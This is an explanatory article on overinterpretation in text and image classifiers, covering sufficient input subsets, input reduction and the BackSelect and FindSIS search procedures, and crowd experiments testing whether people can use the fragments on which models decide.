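# Overinterpretation in language models: accurate predictions from text fragments that people find meaningless

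## What does it mean for a text classifier to overinterpret its input?

Overinterpretation is a failure in which a machine-learning model makes a confident decision from part of its input that contains nothing a person would count as evidence for that decision. Researchers coined the word for image classifiers, but one of the clearest early cases comes from text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a reading-comprehension model a passage about how Nikola Tesla took $100,000 that John Jacob Astor IV had invested in a new lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. They then left the passage unchanged and removed words from the question until only "did" remained. The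 model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Nobody can answer a question that consists only of the word "did", but a person who has the passage might still guess well, because a two-sentence passage contains few things worth asking about. Another example from the same paper is harder to explain this way. The passage names the places where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. The first word removed from the question was "Broncos". Without it, either team's practice site would be a valid answer, yet the model kept predicting the Broncos' site with almost the same confidence.

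### Some vocabulary

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes: a review into positive or negative, say, or a photograph into one of a thousand kinds of object. A text classifier receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

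$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

People read these numbers as class probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence.

The model in the Tesla example is also a classifier, with the words of the passage as its classes. It assigns each word one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. It then returns the stretch of text for which the first word's start probability multiplied by the last word's end probability is highest, so it returns some stretch of the passage whatever the question is. When the question made no sense, the model could still have spread its probability over many words, but it concentrated it on a few.

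A model can be highly confident and still be wrong. If a model's confidence were reliable, about 70 percent of the answers it gave with 70 percent confidence would be correct. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy for several language models and found that all of them were overconfident.

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples labeled with their correct classes, by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on a test set of examples it has not seen. The two sets usually come from the same source, so any oddities in the source will appear in both.

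To find out which parts of an input a model needs, researchers mask the rest by replacing each word or pixel with a neutral value, such as the average over the whole dataset, so that the model gets no information from it. Feng and colleagues deleted words instead. Both methods leave only a fragment of the original input.

### The definition and the three claims inside it

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, say that a classifier overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions of an image that "contain no semantically salient features", meaning nothing that a person would connect with the class. For text, "regions" can be read as "words". To detect the problem, they also require that the patterns carry over to test data. With this requirement, the full claim that a model overinterprets has three parts,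 each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the fragment suffices for the model. Write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ given input $x$, and $x_S$ for the same input with everything outside the fragment $S$ masked. The fragment suffices if

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher picks in advance, for example 0.99. Checking this takes a single run of the model. A minimal fragment that passes is a sufficient input subset, a notion from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*.

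Passing this check is not a fault in itself. The 2019 paper applied it to neural networks that predict a reviewer's rating of a beer's aroma from the text of the review. The fragments that were enough for a high rating included "smell amazing wonderful" and "grapefruit mango pineapple". Most readers would have drawn the same conclusion from those words, so ignoring the rest of the review did little harm.

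Overinterpretation also requires that the pattern in the fragment hold on data the model has never seen. A fragment might instead trigger a quirk of one network and carry no information about the label. Running the original model on more fragments cannot distinguish these cases, because the procedure keeps only fragments on which that model repeats its own prediction. The usual check is to train a new model on fragments alone and measure its accuracy on fragments of unseen examples.

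The remaining claim is that people find no evidence in the fragment. Testing this requires human readers, because a researcher's impression that something looks like gibberish is a poor substitute. The answer is often a matter of degree. In the small photographs that Carter, Jain and colleagues used, a few blue pixels may suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. A fragment can also point a person to the wrong answer. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the model had to say how the sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" relates to a description of a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. It correctly answered that the two contradict each other. When the sentence was cut down to "dancing", the model still answered "contradiction", though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. The couple in the description are dancing, so the word is evidence of agreement, if it is evidence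 of anything.

The 2018 examples are evidence that a fragment can be enough for the model's prediction, and Feng and colleagues also showed their fragments to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues point out that Feng's group did not examine whether the patterns are properties of the dataset.

### How it differs from related failures

Overinterpretation is most similar to overfitting. A model that overfits has learned patterns that appear in its training examples only by chance, and developers can catch it because accuracy falls on the test set, where those patterns are missing. Overinterpretation need not lower test accuracy, since the pattern the model relies on may be just as common in the test set. To check whether overfitting caused their results, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of the reading model saved after each pass through the training data. The early versions,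 which had had less time to overfit, behaved much like the final one.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, typically so slightly that a person would not notice, in order to change the model's prediction. Here things run the other way: the input loses its meaning for a person while the prediction stays put. The pixels or words that survive keep their original values, so nobody has slipped new information in. (The masked input as a whole is still a strange object that the model never met in training. Whether it treats the fragment the same way inside a complete text is a separate matter.)

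In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that image networks can be highly confident about synthetic patterns in which people recognise nothing. Feng and colleagues call such inputs "rubbish examples" and include their own reduced questions among them. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) lists those questions alongside word salad and sentences of made-up words. Random noise, however, has no correct label and lies far from anything in the training data, whereas a fragment comes from a real example with a real label, so it may carry a real signal.

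Overinterpretation is hardest to distinguish from shortcuts that a person can name. The standard example of such a shortcut is the ruler in photographs of skin. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a mole when they already suspect cancer, so in many image collections rulers appear more often beside malignant moles. Fujisawa, Inoue and Nakamura (2019), in *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, cite a 2018 study by Narla and colleagues in which classifiers had learned this association.

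Researchers can test a known shortcut directly. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars in six designs to images of 130 moles and melanomas, then ran the images through a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. Without scale bars, the classifier correctly identified 87.9 percent of the benign moles as benign. With four of the six designs, that figure fell to between 0 and 43.9 percent, while the share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

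Such an experiment is impossible when nobody can say what the pattern is, because there is nothing like the ruler to paste in. This is the practical reason to distinguish the two failures, though researchers do not always do so. Carter, Jain and colleagues open their paper with the ruler, and some of their examples of overinterpretation make sense when the fragment is laid over the full picture. The pixels that are enough for a prediction of "giant panda" include bamboo, and those for "pizza" fall largely on the plate and the table. Seen alone, the same pixels look like scattered dots, so whether a fragment counts as meaningless can depend on what the person judging it gets to see.

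### How the term reached language models

In a paper posted in April 2018, Feng and colleagues described a procedure they named input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. It often left only one or two words, in tasks ranging from reading comprehension to answering questions about pictures. They called such results "pathologies" and attributed them mainly to training. A model trained only to give the correct label a high probability is never trained to be uncertain, so its confidence need not drop when the input stops making sense.

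The sufficient input subsets method followed in October 2018, in a paper published the next year. It was meant to explain models' decisions, and the paper's text examples were mostly readable. In March 2020, an overlapping group of researchers applied the method to two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, found fragments that looked meaningless, and introduced the word "overinterpretation". Their paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Its diagnosis differs from that of Feng and colleagues. Brandon Carter, the lead author, calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem" in MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* (2021), a university news article about the work.

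The two diagnoses can both be true, but they imply different results when a new model is trained on the fragments. If the only problem is that models assign high confidence when they should not, the fragments need not contain any information, and the new model should learn little. If the problem is in the data, the new model should do well, as it did for images. That result may not hold for text, because a single word has far less room for a hidden pattern than a few dozen pixels do.

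In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the term to pre-trained language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before being adapted to a task. They studied BERT, XLNet and an early GPT, along with systems for searching code, summarising it and spotting duplicate bug reports. In one example, a code-search system still finds the right code when the query "Read a text file line by line" is cut to the letters "red" and "lin". Li and colleagues regard this remnant as incomprehensible, which seems too strong, since a programmer who knew it came from a search query might well guess "read" and "line". Their definition is also looser than the original, because it covers any irrelevant relationship that a model exploits. One of their illustrations is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the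 snow in the background, a shortcut that people can easily recognise.

All of these models are old by 2026 standards. Research on current systems more often shortens the prompt, the instructions and examples that a user supplies, and the results can look rather different. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what the models needed. Its procedure removed explanatory prose more readily than the logical structure, which a person can still follow.

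### Benchmark scores and explanations

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed test set. A model that overinterprets can score well on a benchmark without having learned the task, though people tend to take a high score as a sign that it has. If a dataset contains a pattern that goes with the labels only because of how someone collected the data, a model can use the pattern to do well on the test set and then fail on data from elsewhere. More test examples from the same source will not reveal the problem. MIT's article suggests a different check, in which an engineer extracts the smallest image fragment that a self-driving car's classifier labels as a stop sign. If the fragment shows a tree branch, the car may stop in the wrong places.

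Explanations of individual predictions have a related problem. A common kind, the heatmap, highlights the words that matter most to a prediction, often by removing each word in turn and recording how far confidence falls. Feng and colleagues noticed that the highlighted words usually look sensible to people, but the words left after input reduction do not, even though both methods use the same measure of importance. Conversely, for many reviews in the beer-review study, the sentences that human annotators had marked as conveying the reviewer's opinion of the aroma were not enough on their own to preserve the network's prediction.

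Carter, Jain and colleagues argue against methods that favor explanations people find reasonable. If a model relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation of its decisions will look like nonsense, so one that looks sensible will mislead users about how the model works.

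## How is a sufficient input subset found?

Checking that a fragment suffices takes a single run of the model. Finding a small one is much harder, because a 100-word review has $2^{100}$ possible fragments, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try. There is probably no shortcut that always works. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that finding the smallest sufficient fragment is NP-complete for a common kind of neural network, which means that no known method is fast on every large input. Settling for a nearly smallest fragment does not help much, because they also proved that for an input with $n$ features, guaranteeing a size within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the minimum is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

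These results concern the worst case, and a simple method may still do well on most inputs. Researchers therefore use greedy searches, which remove features one at a time, each time choosing the feature whose removal lowers the model's confidence the least. The fragment they find is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

### The three criteria

A text can contain more than one sufficient fragment. In their 2019 paper, Carter and colleagues therefore look for a collection of them, $S_1, \dots, S_K$, with no feature in more than one fragment. As before, $f(x_S)$ is the confidence on fragment $S$ alone and $\tau$ is the threshold. The collection should meet three criteria:

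1. Each fragment is enough by itself: $f(x_{S_k}) \geq \tau$ for every $k$.
2. No smaller part of a fragment is enough: there is no $S' \subset S_k$ with $f(x_{S'}) \geq \tau$.
3. Whatever lies outside all the fragments is not enough: $f(x_R) < \tau$, where $R$ contains every feature that is in none of them.

Without the second criterion, the whole text would count as a sufficient fragment. The third is needed because a model may be able to reach the same decision from several separate phrases, and a single fragment would then show only one of them. Most of the beer reviews in the 2019 study yielded one or two fragments, and one long, enthusiastic review yielded three.

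The procedure applies only when the model's confidence for the full input reaches $\tau$, so its results describe only confident decisions. The number of examples this excludes depends on the model. In the later image study by Carter and colleagues, which used a threshold of 0.99, three networks reached this threshold on between 7,829 and 9,048 of 10,000 test images.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a feature. For text it is usually a word, but when Li and colleagues applied the same three criteria to code search, the fragment in their example, "red" and "lin", consisted of parts of words. Parts of words are more likely to look like gibberish than whole words are, regardless of how the model makes its predictions.

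### Removing features and putting them back

The search uses three routines, which Carter and colleagues call BackSelect, FindSIS and SIScollection.

BackSelect puts the features in order. It starts from the full input, masks each feature in turn and records the model's confidence each time. It then permanently masks the feature whose removal leaves the confidence highest,

$$i^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{i \in S} f(x_{S \setminus \{i\}})$$

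and places it on top of a pile. It repeats this with the features that are still unmasked until none are left. The features at the bottom of the pile were the easiest to do without, and those at the top went last.

FindSIS then starts with every feature masked and restores features from the top of the pile, one at a time, until the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored features are the fragment.

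SIScollection runs these two routines repeatedly. Once it has a fragment, it masks those features for good and checks the rest of the input. If the confidence is still at least $\tau$, it looks for another fragment among the remaining features, and otherwise it stops. (The published listing returns every fragment except the last one found. This must be a slip, because an input with a single sufficient fragment would then yield nothing.)

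If the model's confidence reaches $\tau$ even with every feature masked, the procedure returns no fragment, because the decision is the model's default and no particular word is responsible for it. This rule excludes one trivial explanation for strange fragments, that the model gives the same answer to almost any input.

Starting with the full text and removing words matters when words depend on each other. A search that started from nothing and kept adding the most helpful word could easily miss the phrase "not bad", because neither word suggests a positive review by itself.

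### A worked example

Suppose two models read the review "service slow but wine superb" and decide whether it is positive. Each model has a weight for every word. It adds up the weights of the unmasked words, subtracts 1, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function:

$$f(x_S) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = -1 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The models differ only in the weights of "but" and "superb".

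| | service | slow | but | wine | superb | Confidence on full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of $\tau = 0.8$, both models confidently call the review positive, so the procedure applies to both.

For Model A, BackSelect first tries masking each of the five words on its own. Masking "service" leaves the confidence at 0.88, and masking "slow" raises it to 0.98. Masking "wine" lowers it to 0.82, "but" to 0.62 and "superb" to 0.27. Because masking "slow" leaves the highest confidence, BackSelect removes that word first and then tries the other four again.

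| Removal | Model A masks | Confidence left | Model B masks | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | 0.98 | slow | 0.97 |
| 2 | service | 0.98 | service | 0.97 |
| 3 | wine | 0.97 | wine | 0.95 |
| 4 | but | 0.88 | superb | 0.88 |
| 5 | superb | 0.27 | but | 0.27 |

FindSIS starts from the fully masked review, where both models have a confidence of 0.27. For Model A, it restores "superb", which raises the confidence to 0.88, and stops. The other four words together give only 0.27, so the collection contains one fragment, {superb}. For Model B, restoring "but" is enough to reach 0.88. The rest of the review gives only 0.18, so the only fragment is {but}.

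Most people would agree that "superb" is a reason to call a review positive and that "but" alone is not. The models give the same label with similar confidence, so their accuracy on reviews like this one would not reveal the difference between them. The procedure does reveal it, but it returns {superb} and {but} in the same form, so a person still has to judge which one makes sense.

Masking "slow" made both models more confident. The search tends to mask words that count against a decision first, and Carter and colleagues also saw this in real beer reviews. They could mask most of a review without changing their network's prediction, which then fell rapidly as they masked the last few words. A fragment can therefore receive higher confidence than the full text without containing any better evidence, because the words that counted against the decision are gone.

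### Why the removal runs to the end

In the worked example, BackSelect could have stopped as soon as the confidence dropped below 0.8 and found the same answer, because both models add up the contributions of individual words. Real networks respond to combinations of words, so their confidence can drop below the threshold and then recover.

Consider the text "not bad superb" and a model with these made-up confidences:

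| Unmasked words | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad superb | 0.95 |
| bad superb | 0.60 |
| not bad | 0.55 |
| not superb | 0.30 |
| superb | 0.90 |

Removing any one word lowers the confidence below 0.8, so a search that stopped there would return all three words. BackSelect continues. It removes "not", which lowers the confidence least, and then "bad", which raises it back to 0.90. FindSIS restores "superb" first and then stops, because that word is sufficient on its own.

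Carter and colleagues give a real example using an image of a handwritten 9. With a threshold of 0.7, stopping at the first drop below it would have produced a fragment with a confidence of 0.700. By continuing, they found a much smaller fragment with a confidence of 0.704 and a shape that was easier to interpret.

### What the procedure guarantees

Running the procedure to the end does not always find the smallest fragment. If the confidence for "not bad" in the table above were 0.70 instead of 0.55, removing "superb" would lower the confidence least, so it would be removed first. If neither "not" nor "bad" reached the threshold alone, FindSIS would then have to restore the whole phrase, even though "superb" alone would have given 0.90. This result would not meet the second criterion.

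Carter and colleagues prove a weaker property: removing any single feature from the fragment brings the confidence below $\tau$. From this fragment, BackSelect next removed the feature whose removal left the confidence highest. The confidence must then have been below $\tau$, because otherwise FindSIS would have stopped at the smaller set. Removing any other single feature would have lowered the confidence at least as much. The argument does not cover removing two features at once, which "not bad superb" requires. Carter and colleagues also prove that the fragment is the smallest sufficient one among the sets that BackSelect passed through.

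The guarantees are stronger for some simple models. If a model adds up weighted features and passes the total through an increasing function, as Models A and B do, the procedure meets all three criteria. In addition, no other fragment of the same size gives a higher confidence than the first one found. If a model's output is the maximum of several detectors, each applied to a separate group of words, under suitable conditions the procedure returns each group as its own fragment. If the output is the minimum, so that every detector must respond, the procedure returns all the groups as one fragment.

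The third criterion is also weaker than it sounds. Carter and colleagues say that no sufficient subset remains outside the collection, but the procedure can miss some because it tests the remaining words only as a group. Suppose a model gives both "but" and "superb" a weight of 3 and "slow" a weight of −2, and is given "slow but superb". Either "but" or "superb" would be enough alone, at 0.88. Once the procedure has found one of them, the other is left with "slow", and the search ends because their combined confidence is only 0.50. Since "but" and "superb" have equal weights, an arbitrary tie-break decides which one the procedure returns. So when it returns a meaningless fragment, that fragment is enough for the model, but a readable one may have been enough too.

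### The cost of the search

With $p$ features, BackSelect runs the model $p$ times to choose the first removal, $p-1$ times for the second, and so on:

$$p + (p-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}$$

That is 15 runs for the five-word review and 5,050 for a review of 100 words. Each further fragment requires another search of roughly the same size, so finding $k$ fragments takes on the order of $p^2k$ runs. The trials within one step are independent, so a graphics processor can run many of them at once, which reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation.

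The computation is manageable for short texts, and researchers still use the same greedy scheme. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies it to the reasoning that large language models write before answering. At each step, it deletes the token whose removal least reduces the probability of the answer, or the joint probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer. It recalculates every remaining token's importance after each deletion. Like BackSelect, it is not guaranteed to find the best subset.

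### What to put in place of a missing word

In the worked example, masking a word just meant leaving out its weight. A real network needs some input at that position, or a shorter text. Such networks represent each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and researchers have several ways to make a word disappear:

- replace its embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary;
- replace its embedding with zeros;
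- replace the word with a special mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT saw during pre-training, when they learned to guess hidden words;
- delete the word and close the gap.

Carter and colleagues chose to mask words with the average embedding. To check this choice, they picked a random word from a random beer review 10,000 times and replaced it with either the average embedding or another word drawn at random. On average, both replacements changed the predicted aroma score by only about −0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes varied slightly less with the average embedding, with a standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.018. Replacing the word with zeros or deleting it changed the predictions more. Carter and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods give the network information, which a mask should not do. The average embedding also gives the same result every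 time, unlike random words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared ways of removing tokens from the input of two newer networks, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each network on each of two datasets, removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the removed tokens with the mask token or changed the network's attention settings so that it ignored the removed positions. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than changing the attention settings did.

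Hase and colleagues did not test the average embedding, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Both found zeros and deletion more disruptive than the best alternative. The mask token is a natural choice for BERT, but a network that had never seen it, such as the one Carter and colleagues trained on beer reviews, would have learned nothing about it.

Deleting words also shortens the text and brings together words that were apart. For example, deleting "at all" from "not at all bad" leaves "not bad". Masking words preserves the text's length and the position of each remaining word, which can be useful information to the network. Researchers disagree about how fair a test these altered inputs provide.

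### Input reduction

The procedure that Feng and colleagues used in 2018 is simpler. They define the importance of a word $x_i$ as the amount of confidence the model loses when that word is deleted:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the label the model predicted for the full text, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. Input reduction deletes the word with the lowest importance and then recalculates the importance of the remaining words.

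At each step, input reduction removes the word with the lowest importance, which is the word whose removal leaves the highest confidence. BackSelect makes the same kind of choice at each step, but it runs until nothing is left, while input reduction has no confidence threshold and stops when the predicted label first changes.

For example, when the model was asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", its confidence in the first and last words of its answer was 0.90 and 0.89. After five words were removed, the question was "Where did practice Super?" and the confidence was 0.93 and 0.90. Removing "Where" as well lowered the confidence to 0.40 and 0.50, although Feng and colleagues describe it in their caption as high throughout. The answer was still the same, so "did practice Super?" counted as a valid reduction. It would have failed if both numbers had to be at least 0.8.

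In a task with three possible labels, a prediction can in principle stay the same with confidence barely above one third. It may even be the model's default prediction, which SIScollection would have screened out. Low confidence was not typical, however. Across the examples, confidence fell slightly for reading comprehension and for judging how two sentences relate, and rose for questions about pictures.

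Deleting every word in turn requires one run of the model per word at every step. Feng and colleagues avoid this with the gradient, which measures how quickly the confidence changes as each number in an embedding changes. If $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, then

$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(y \mid x)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this value for every word at once. The formula estimates the effect of shrinking the word's embedding to zero rather than deleting the word, and it assumes that the confidence changes linearly. Feng and colleagues report that it still selected the same words for removal as trying every deletion.

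They also wanted the shortest possible result, and always deleting the least important word may not lead there. They therefore added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions of the text at the same time. When $L$ words are left, it considers deleting any of the

$$\max(1, \min(5, L - 3))$$

least important ones. A ten-word question thus has five candidates for deletion, a six-word question has three, and a question of four words or fewer has one. Larger beams gave similar results. The average reduced text was 2.27 words long for reading comprehension, 1.50 for sentence pairs and 2.30 for questions about pictures.

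Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest inputs are potentially the most meaningless. Beam search tries more fragments than a single path of deletions does, and it favours short fragments over readable ones. Its results are good evidence that a model keeps its prediction on some meaningless fragments, but they do not show how often ordinary shortening of the text would produce such fragments.

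### Removing many features at once

BackSelect is too slow to be practical for large inputs. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 features, so finding a single fragment would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, for their study of the ImageNet dataset.

It saves time in two ways. As in input reduction, a gradient replaces the separate trials. The researchers write the mask as a grid $M$, with 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one, and calculate

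$$\nabla_M f(x \odot (1 - M))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. Each entry estimates how the confidence would change if that pixel became a little more masked. The pixels with the highest values are the ones whose loss should hurt least, or even help. The second saving is that the procedure masks $k$ of these pixels per step instead of one. When the whole image is masked, it restores the groups in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

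Carter and colleagues used $k = 100$, which reduces the 4 billion runs to about 900 gradient calculations. A batch of 32 images, spread over ten graphics processors, took one or two minutes. The original procedure took 30 to 60 seconds for a single, much smaller CIFAR-10 image.

The fragments are always sufficient, because the procedure runs the network to check its confidence before stopping. Carter and colleagues note that they may be larger than those from the original search. The procedure adds pixels back in groups of 100, so the last group can include some that were not needed, and there is no longer a guarantee that every feature in the fragment is necessary.

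Long texts raise the same problem. For a document of 10,000 words, BackSelect would need to run the model about 50 million times, while the faster version would need 100 gradient calculations if it removed words in groups of 100. However, the faster version requires access to the model's internals, whereas BackSelect needs only the model's outputs.

The two versions can also find different fragments in the same image. When Carter and colleagues ran both on CIFAR-10, this time with $k = 1$, the gradient version selected pixels near the edges more often. For one network, the pixels selected by the original search clustered along the bottom border. The researchers suspected that this came from how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they added tiny random numbers to break the ties, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. Ties can arise in text too, for example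 when a model is so confident that deleting any one of many words makes no measurable difference.

Carter and colleagues argue that overinterpretation does not depend on the search method, since both versions produced fragments that people could not interpret. This seems right about whether such fragments exist. But where the fragments lie in an input depends partly on the search, so their location is weaker evidence about which parts of the input the model normally uses.

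### How the fragments compare with other explanations

Many explanation methods give every word a score instead of looking for a sufficient fragment. Carter and colleagues compared backward selection with three of them on the beer reviews:

- LIME removes random sets of words from the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The weights of the linear model are the scores.
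- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.
- Single-word perturbation scores each word by masking it alone.

A predicted rating of 0.85 or more counted as positive. In one comparison, the other three methods could each keep only as many words as backward selection had kept. The predicted rating from their top-scoring words was often far below 0.85.

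In the other comparison, FindSIS restored words in the order of each method's scores until the prediction reached the threshold. This made every fragment sufficient, so the methods were compared on fragment length. The table gives the median length as a percentage of the review, with the maximum in brackets.

| Order of words from | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9 (17.3) | 2.6 (10.6) | 2.4 (13.7) |
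| Single-word perturbation | 5.1 (18.3) | 3.0 (14.9) | 2.8 (11.8) |
| LIME | 7.2 (84.0) | 3.7 (98.2) | 3.0 (57.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 (89.7) | 3.7 (89.3) | 3.2 (56.1) |

Backward selection had the shortest median fragment length every time, but only by a small margin over single-word perturbation, and for palate its longest fragment was slightly longer than perturbation's. The methods differed most in their worst cases. With LIME or integrated gradients, some reviews needed most of their text before the prediction reached the threshold.

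Single-word perturbation would give the same order as backward selection for Models A and B, because their words do not interact. When words do interact, its scores can be misleading. If a review contains both "amazing" and "wonderful", masking either word may have little effect on the prediction because the other is still there, so both receive low scores. Backward selection recalculates the scores after each removal, so the remaining word becomes important once the other is gone.

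A word's importance score can change greatly when another word is deleted. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the question asked which company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest. "Advertisement" was the most important word in the question after one deletion and the least important after the next.

The test favours backward selection, which searches directly for small sufficient fragments, while LIME and integrated gradients were designed for other purposes. Integrated gradients probably also did worse because of how Carter and colleagues combined its scores. The method scores each of the 100 numbers in a word's embedding, and they added up the absolute values of these scores. This discards the sign, so a word that counts strongly against a positive rating can rank as high as one that supports it. Restoring such words would lower the prediction and make the fragment longer.

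A later study by Hase and colleagues nevertheless found similar results. They tested several methods of selecting words on BERT, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. They measured how much confidence the model lost when it received only the selected words, averaged over fragments containing 5 to 50 percent of the text. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the loss was 44 percentage points for integrated gradients and 20 for LIME. When they instead drew fragments at random and kept the best one, the model was 1.5 points more confident than it was on the full text. Random search beat LIME on this measure in nine of ten comparisons.

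Methods that test fragments on the model are thus better at finding sufficient ones than methods that score words separately. The success of random search suggests that fragments that produce confident predictions are not rare, at least in short texts.

A short fragment is not necessarily a correct explanation, and for beer reviews there is no independent record of what the network should be using. DNA allows a better test because biologists have already catalogued the short sequences where certain proteins attach. Carter and colleagues trained 422 networks, each to predict where one such protein attaches, and compared the fragments with the catalogue. The fragments found by backward selection matched the known sequences more closely than those found by the other methods. The search can therefore recover the right features when a network has learned them, as these networks presumably had,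 given how well they predicted.

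## Can people make sense of the fragments on which models decide?

Biologists already had a catalogue of the DNA sequences that matter, but nobody has one for questions or reviews. Researchers who want to know whether a fragment of text contains evidence therefore have to show it to people, because their own impression is not enough. Li and colleagues, for example, gave only their own assessment when they wrote of their software examples that humans "simply cannot read the masked text".

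### The 2018 crowd experiments

Feng and colleagues tested people on three tasks, each with its own neural network from 2017:

- In SQuAD, a passage comes with a question, and the answer is a stretch of the passage. The network was DrQA's Document Reader.
- In SNLI, a description of a scene comes with a second sentence, which may follow from the description (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). The network was BiMPM.
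- In VQA, a picture comes with a question. The network was Show, Ask, Attend and Answer.

The researchers took 200 examples per task that the network had answered correctly and shortened the question or the second sentence by input reduction, often to only one or two words. One group of crowd workers received the full versions and another the fragments. Both could see the whole passage, description or picture.

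| Task | Accuracy on full text | Accuracy on fragment | Preferred fragment to random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one. The other numbers are percentages.

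The method guaranteed that the networks would score 100 percent on both the full texts and the fragments, because the sample contained only correct predictions and input reduction stops before the predicted label changes. If someone had instead kept the words that people said they needed, the networks might have lost accuracy while people kept theirs. The useful comparison is therefore between the two groups of workers.

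Workers who saw only fragments of the questions did far worse on SQuAD and VQA, though they still got a fair number of answers right. Some of those correct answers must have been guesses based on the passage or picture. In one VQA example, the question "What color is the flower?" was reduced to "flower?", and the network still answered "yellow". A person looking at the picture might say "yes", or might guess that the question was about the colour. No third group saw the passage or picture without a question, so the experiment cannot measure how much the fragments helped.

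Random guessing among SNLI's three labels is right a third of the time. Workers given fragments scored well above this on contradictions and below it on entailments. They may simply have had a default answer. Someone who reads a description and then a single unconnected word might choose "contradiction" because nothing in the description supports the word. A worker with this habit would score well on contradictions without learning anything from the fragments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people label such pairs, describes an annotator who did something similar. The annotator first labeled a pair neutral because the people in the scene "could be in Colorado", but chose contradiction when a picture replaced the description, because there was no evidence that it was Colorado.

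A default answer does not explain the whole pattern, however. Suppose the workers' answers had nothing to do with the correct label. They would then choose each label equally often whatever the right answer was, and because the three rates add up to 100 percent, the accuracies $a$ for the three classes would too:

$$a_{\text{entailment}} + a_{\text{neutral}} + a_{\text{contradiction}} = 100$$

The actual sum is 140.92 for the fragments and 208.00 for the full sentences, so the fragments preserved about 38 percent of the workers' advantage over uninformed guessing. The descriptions alone probably didn't give workers this advantage, since the makers of SNLI collected a sentence of each kind for every description. The fragments themselves must have helped. If a description is of a man playing the guitar, for instance, the word "sleeping" alone is a fair reason to suspect a contradiction. "Meaningless"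 is therefore too strong a word for some of these fragments, although others, such as "dancing" in the earlier example, mislead people.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test. Feng and colleagues deleted random words from each example until it was as short as the fragment. They then showed workers the original and both short versions, and asked which short version they preferred. Workers split about evenly, except that they leaned towards the random words for entailment and towards the fragments for VQA. Input reduction evidently does not pick out words that people find especially fitting. But a random word from a short sentence can happen to be the important one, so a fragment that people like no better than random words may still contain useful ones.

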